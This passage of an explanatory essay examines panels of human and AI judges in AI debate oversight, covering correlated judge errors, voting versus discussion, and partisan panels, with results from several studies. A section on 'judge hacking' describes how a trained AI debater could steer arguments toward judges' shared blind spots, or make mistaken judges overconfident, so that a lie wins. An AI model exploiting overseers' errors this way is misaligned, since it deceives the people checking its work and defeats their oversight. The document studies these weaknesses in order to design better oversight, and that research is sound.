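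Disagreement within a panel is just as hard to interpret. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates. The judges may have brought different insights, or they may have been partly guessing. The researchers had no correct verdicts to check the jury's decisions against, so they didn't rely on the jury for their main findings.

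### Making mistakes less alike

One simple way to reduce some shared errors is to use stronger judges, which Yang and colleagues found were less biased, though still biased. When the two answers swapped places, Qwen3-1.7B reversed its verdict 32% of the time, and the MiniMax judges did so 12% to 15% of the time. Adding harmless filler text to an answer swayed Qwen3-1.7B in 55% of cases and the MiniMax judges in roughly 13%. Across the eight judges, more accurate judges reversed fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96), though this result comes from one set of questions.

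If every member of a panel reads the answers in the same order, they will all lean towards the same position. Giving some members the opposite order cancels out those leanings without any extra judging. Filler text is harder to deal with, because every member sees it whatever the order.

Another option is to give judges different evidence. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* builds on the 2018 experiment in which a judge had to identify an image from a few pixels. In the new experiments, debate barely did better than pooling one judge's verdicts over several random selections of pixels. With the judge held fixed, debate stayed as accurate when the debaters became more capable, while consultancy became less accurate.

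Random selections work for images because many parts of an image carry similar information. In a proof of several thousand pages with one false step, nearly every random selection would look fine, so a panel of judges would vote to accept the proof. An opponent who could point to the false step would help more than adding any number of judges.

### Debaters who look for the panel's blind spots

These tests all used fixed questions or random evidence, whereas a trained debater can influence which claims the judges rule on. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, analysed this problem with Witte and Akata in a 2026 paper on judge hacking. They considered debates that break a claim into smaller ones until the judge can rule on a single final claim.

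In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on the same argument, Voudouris (2026) assumes two equally capable debaters and a weaker human judge who can monitor only some of what they produce and who makes some systematic errors. The debaters can then steer the argument towards those errors. His partial remedy is a jury, which helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, voting can make the resulting error more likely.

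An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose each judge is reliably wrong about one claim in 20, and different judges have unrelated blind spots. A liar wins by steering the debate to any claim that most of the panel gets wrong. The chance that such a claim exists depends on how many claims the liar can reach:

| Panel | Share of claims that fool the panel | Chance of a winning lie among 100 claims | Among 1,000 claims |
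|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Three judges | 0.7% | 52% | 99.9% |
| Five judges | 0.12% | 11% | 69% |
| Nine judges | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

Independent judges are more valuable here than in the basic theorem, because the liar needs several of them to be wrong about the same claim. But if the judges all have the same blind spots, every row of the table is the same as the first. A panel is also more likely than a single judge to make an error that most of its members are likely to make. If each judge has a 60% chance of getting a certain kind of claim wrong, a panel of three is wrong 65% of the time and a panel of five 68%.

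Human judges are more likely to share some kinds of error than others. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists personal prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of error. Prior beliefs vary between people, so a mixed panel could cancel some of them out. But everyone has limited attention, so a panel of nine would also fail to follow a proof that is too long for one person.

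Panels could also show an overseer where single judges are weak. Irving and colleagues suggested comparing judges' verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, to learn which questions people judge badly. The overseer would need panels for only a sample of debates. But this comparison can't reveal errors that the panel and the single judge share.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested panels of people and of AI judges. They recruited 507 people online and gave them claims about ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

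| How people judged | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Alone, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Alone, debate on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Panel, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
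| Panel, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The gains for single judges after debate and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. The others weren't.

The debate group's 16-point rise is encouraging, but the group started ten points below the consultancy group. If that low start was partly chance, some of the rise may be too. After the arguments, the two groups were nine points apart. Judging from the percentages, they had about 92 and 80 members, so that gap could easily be chance. The study is better evidence that people improved after reading debates than that debate worked better than consultancy.

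The voting figures also need care, because Carro and colleagues formed the panels afterwards by combining answers that people had given on their own, in some cases before joining a discussion. This kept the votes independent, but it also means the experiment can't show whether people make less effort when they know they are one of several judges.

Voting added little. The people whose answers went into the panels were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. Taking a majority vote lowered the first figure to 43.1% and raised the second to 62.5%. Both changes fit the theorem, which says that voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are right less than half the time, and more accurate when they are right more than half the time. So most of the rise from 43.1% to 62.5% came from the debate, and part came from voting lowering the starting point.

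Weighting the votes by confidence may help a little more, since people who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But the percentages imply that there were only 72 panels, and that the weighted vote was right in 47 of them and the simple majority in 45.

Weighting also gives debaters a reason to make judges overconfident. In the same study, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. A debater trained against a weighted panel would gain from making a few mistaken judges feel certain, even if it changed no one's verdict.

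The choice of topics limits the results too. The claims test whether people know a fact, not whether they can follow a long argument. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no outside expert verified them. One general belief they count as true, that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", is debatable.

### AI judges, alone and in panels

Single AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o didn't change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

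Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives a judge new information. It probably gave the stronger models few new facts, which left them little room to improve. The small models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters separately from other differences between the models.

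Each panel consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been given opposing beliefs. The true belief had a majority of one in half the panels, and the false belief did in the other half. No voting method became significantly more accurate after debate. The accuracy of majority voting went from 50.5% to 53.8% with three copies and ended at 56.3% with seven.

We can learn little from these results about whether voting helps with AI judges' ordinary mistakes, because the experiment's design almost guaranteed the results. In panels of three that went on to discuss the debate, copies given the true belief were right 97.1% of the time after reading it, and copies given the false belief were right 3.9% of the time. If judges mostly vote for the belief they were given, and half the panels have a majority with the false belief, the vote will be right about half the time however good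 the debate is. The experiment confirms Voudouris's warning that voting preserves an error when most of the panel shares it.

### Should judges vote or discuss?

Discussion lets judges share what they have noticed, but after they talk to each other, their mistakes are no longer independent. Discussion helps most when few judges find a flaw but anyone can recognise it once they see it. Suppose each judge finds the flaw in 40% of wrong answers and wrongly objects to 10% of right ones. The 40% is about how often people caught the model's mistakes in Recchia and colleagues' first study.

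| Rule for a panel of three | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 40% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 35% | 3% |
| Any one judge can reject | 78% | 27% |

Majority voting catches fewer wrong answers than a single judge, because a judge who finds the flaw is usually outvoted. Letting any one judge reject an answer catches twice as many but also blocks many right ones. Discussion could catch 78% of wrong answers while blocking fewer right ones, if the judge who found the flaw could show it to the others and they could recognize mistaken objections.

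An overseer can also set the threshold for each verdict according to how harmful a mistake would be. *When Consensus Acquits* gives a very old example from the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law. In criminal trials under the Mishnah, a majority of one could acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of two. Judges could also change their votes to acquit but not to convict.

If a rule lets any one judge reject an answer, judges may vote against their own evidence. An objection changes the result only when every other judge has accepted the answer, so a judge with a slight doubt might reason that the others are probably right and stay silent. This would be rational for a judge who only wanted the right verdict, but it would undo much of the benefit of the rule.

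In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion barely changed people's accuracy. They talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, copies that were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

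Copies in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but in panels of different models the pattern reversed:

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

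Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views were more persuasive in the uniform panels, or that copies held assigned false beliefs more firmly than true ones. If the second explanation is right, the result would be partly specific to Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence for panels of three is also weak, because the difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the judges' confidence.

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. But their members differed in both demographic persona and underlying model, so the study can't show which kind of diversity helped. Some of the other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave up false beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 did, which helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, so their results don't show whether such panels should vote or discuss.

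Earlier work also found problems with discussion among AI judges. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and then discuss its verdict with a critic encouraged to disagree. On its own, one judge, a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, gave the same verdict 77% of the time when the answers swapped places. After one round of discussion, this fell to 70% with a copy of the judge as critic and to 59% with DeepSeek-V3 as critic. Further rounds made little difference.

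The judge also became less consistent when the researchers lengthened one answer or claimed that most people preferred it. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. That may be right, but a critic encouraged to disagree could also make verdicts vary more at random, which would lower consistency even if the judge's biases hadn't changed.

Results were better when several judges gave separate verdicts and a final judge read them all. The final judge was less biased than a single judge when it wrote its own verdict, but about as biased when it picked one of the verdicts it had read. This arrangement keeps the first judges independent while letting the final one use their reasons. Carro and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on people, in which Navajas and colleagues combined the conclusions of a few separate group discussions and did better than large crowds whose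 members hadn't talked.

Discussion sometimes seems to help a weak judge a lot. When Yang and colleagues paired the smallest Qwen judge with a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, the final decisions were 32 points more accurate than the first-round ones. The weak judge may simply have adopted the strong judge's verdict. The researchers also warn that their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and didn't track how often this happened. An overseer with the stronger model would probably do better using it alone. In *SLMJury*, no discussion between judges was more accurate than its strongest member.

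### Balanced partisans or neutral judges?

A panel could consist of neutral judges, or of partisans from both sides whose leanings cancel out. Suppose a neutral judge is right 70% of the time whichever side is right. A partisan of A is right 90% of the time when A is right and 50% of the time when B is, and a partisan of B is the reverse. All three are equally good at telling the sides apart, and only their leanings differ. If they vote independently, the panels do as follows:

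| Panel of three | Right when A is right | Right when B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neutral judges | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Three partisans of A | 97.2% | 50% | 73.6% |
| Two partisans of A, one of B | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| One partisan of each side, one neutral judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The balanced panel does slightly better than the neutral one and treats both sides equally. A panel with two partisans of A and one of B matches the balanced panel's average, but accepts lies for A three times as often as lies for B.

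Balancing a panel can also give its neutral judge more reason to check. With two opposing partisans, the neutral judge decides half of all cases, compared with 42% when the other two judges are also neutral. If the partisans never change their minds, the neutral judge decides every case and has as much reason to check as a judge sitting alone. But the panel is then right only 70% of the time, and the other two judges contribute nothing.

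Partisan judges may work harder if they expect to lose. In Stephenson's example, the Republican judge did the research because two Democrats would otherwise have upheld the ruling. This depended on being able to show the Democrats the answer. If the panel only voted, the Republican would have no reason to do the research, because it could change only one vote and the Democrats would still win. Secret, independent voting protects a panel from conformity but removes this motive for effort.

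Balanced panels could be cheaper if AI models played the partisans. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that AI jurors with assigned profiles decided mock criminal cases largely by ideology and affinity, and that their early impressions persisted, as studies of real jurors have also found. Developers can therefore create AI judges with leanings, but those leanings may not match real people's, and copies of one model may share other errors whatever profiles they receive.

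Finding human partisans to balance a panel isn't easy either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* warns that people may accept a wrong argument because it fits what they already believe, but two people with opposite general views can still make the same mistake about a specific claim. An overseer could instead ask candidates for their answer to the question before the debate and choose equal numbers from each side. On obscure topics, though, many of those answers would be guesses, and two people who guessed differently don't necessarily have opposite biases.
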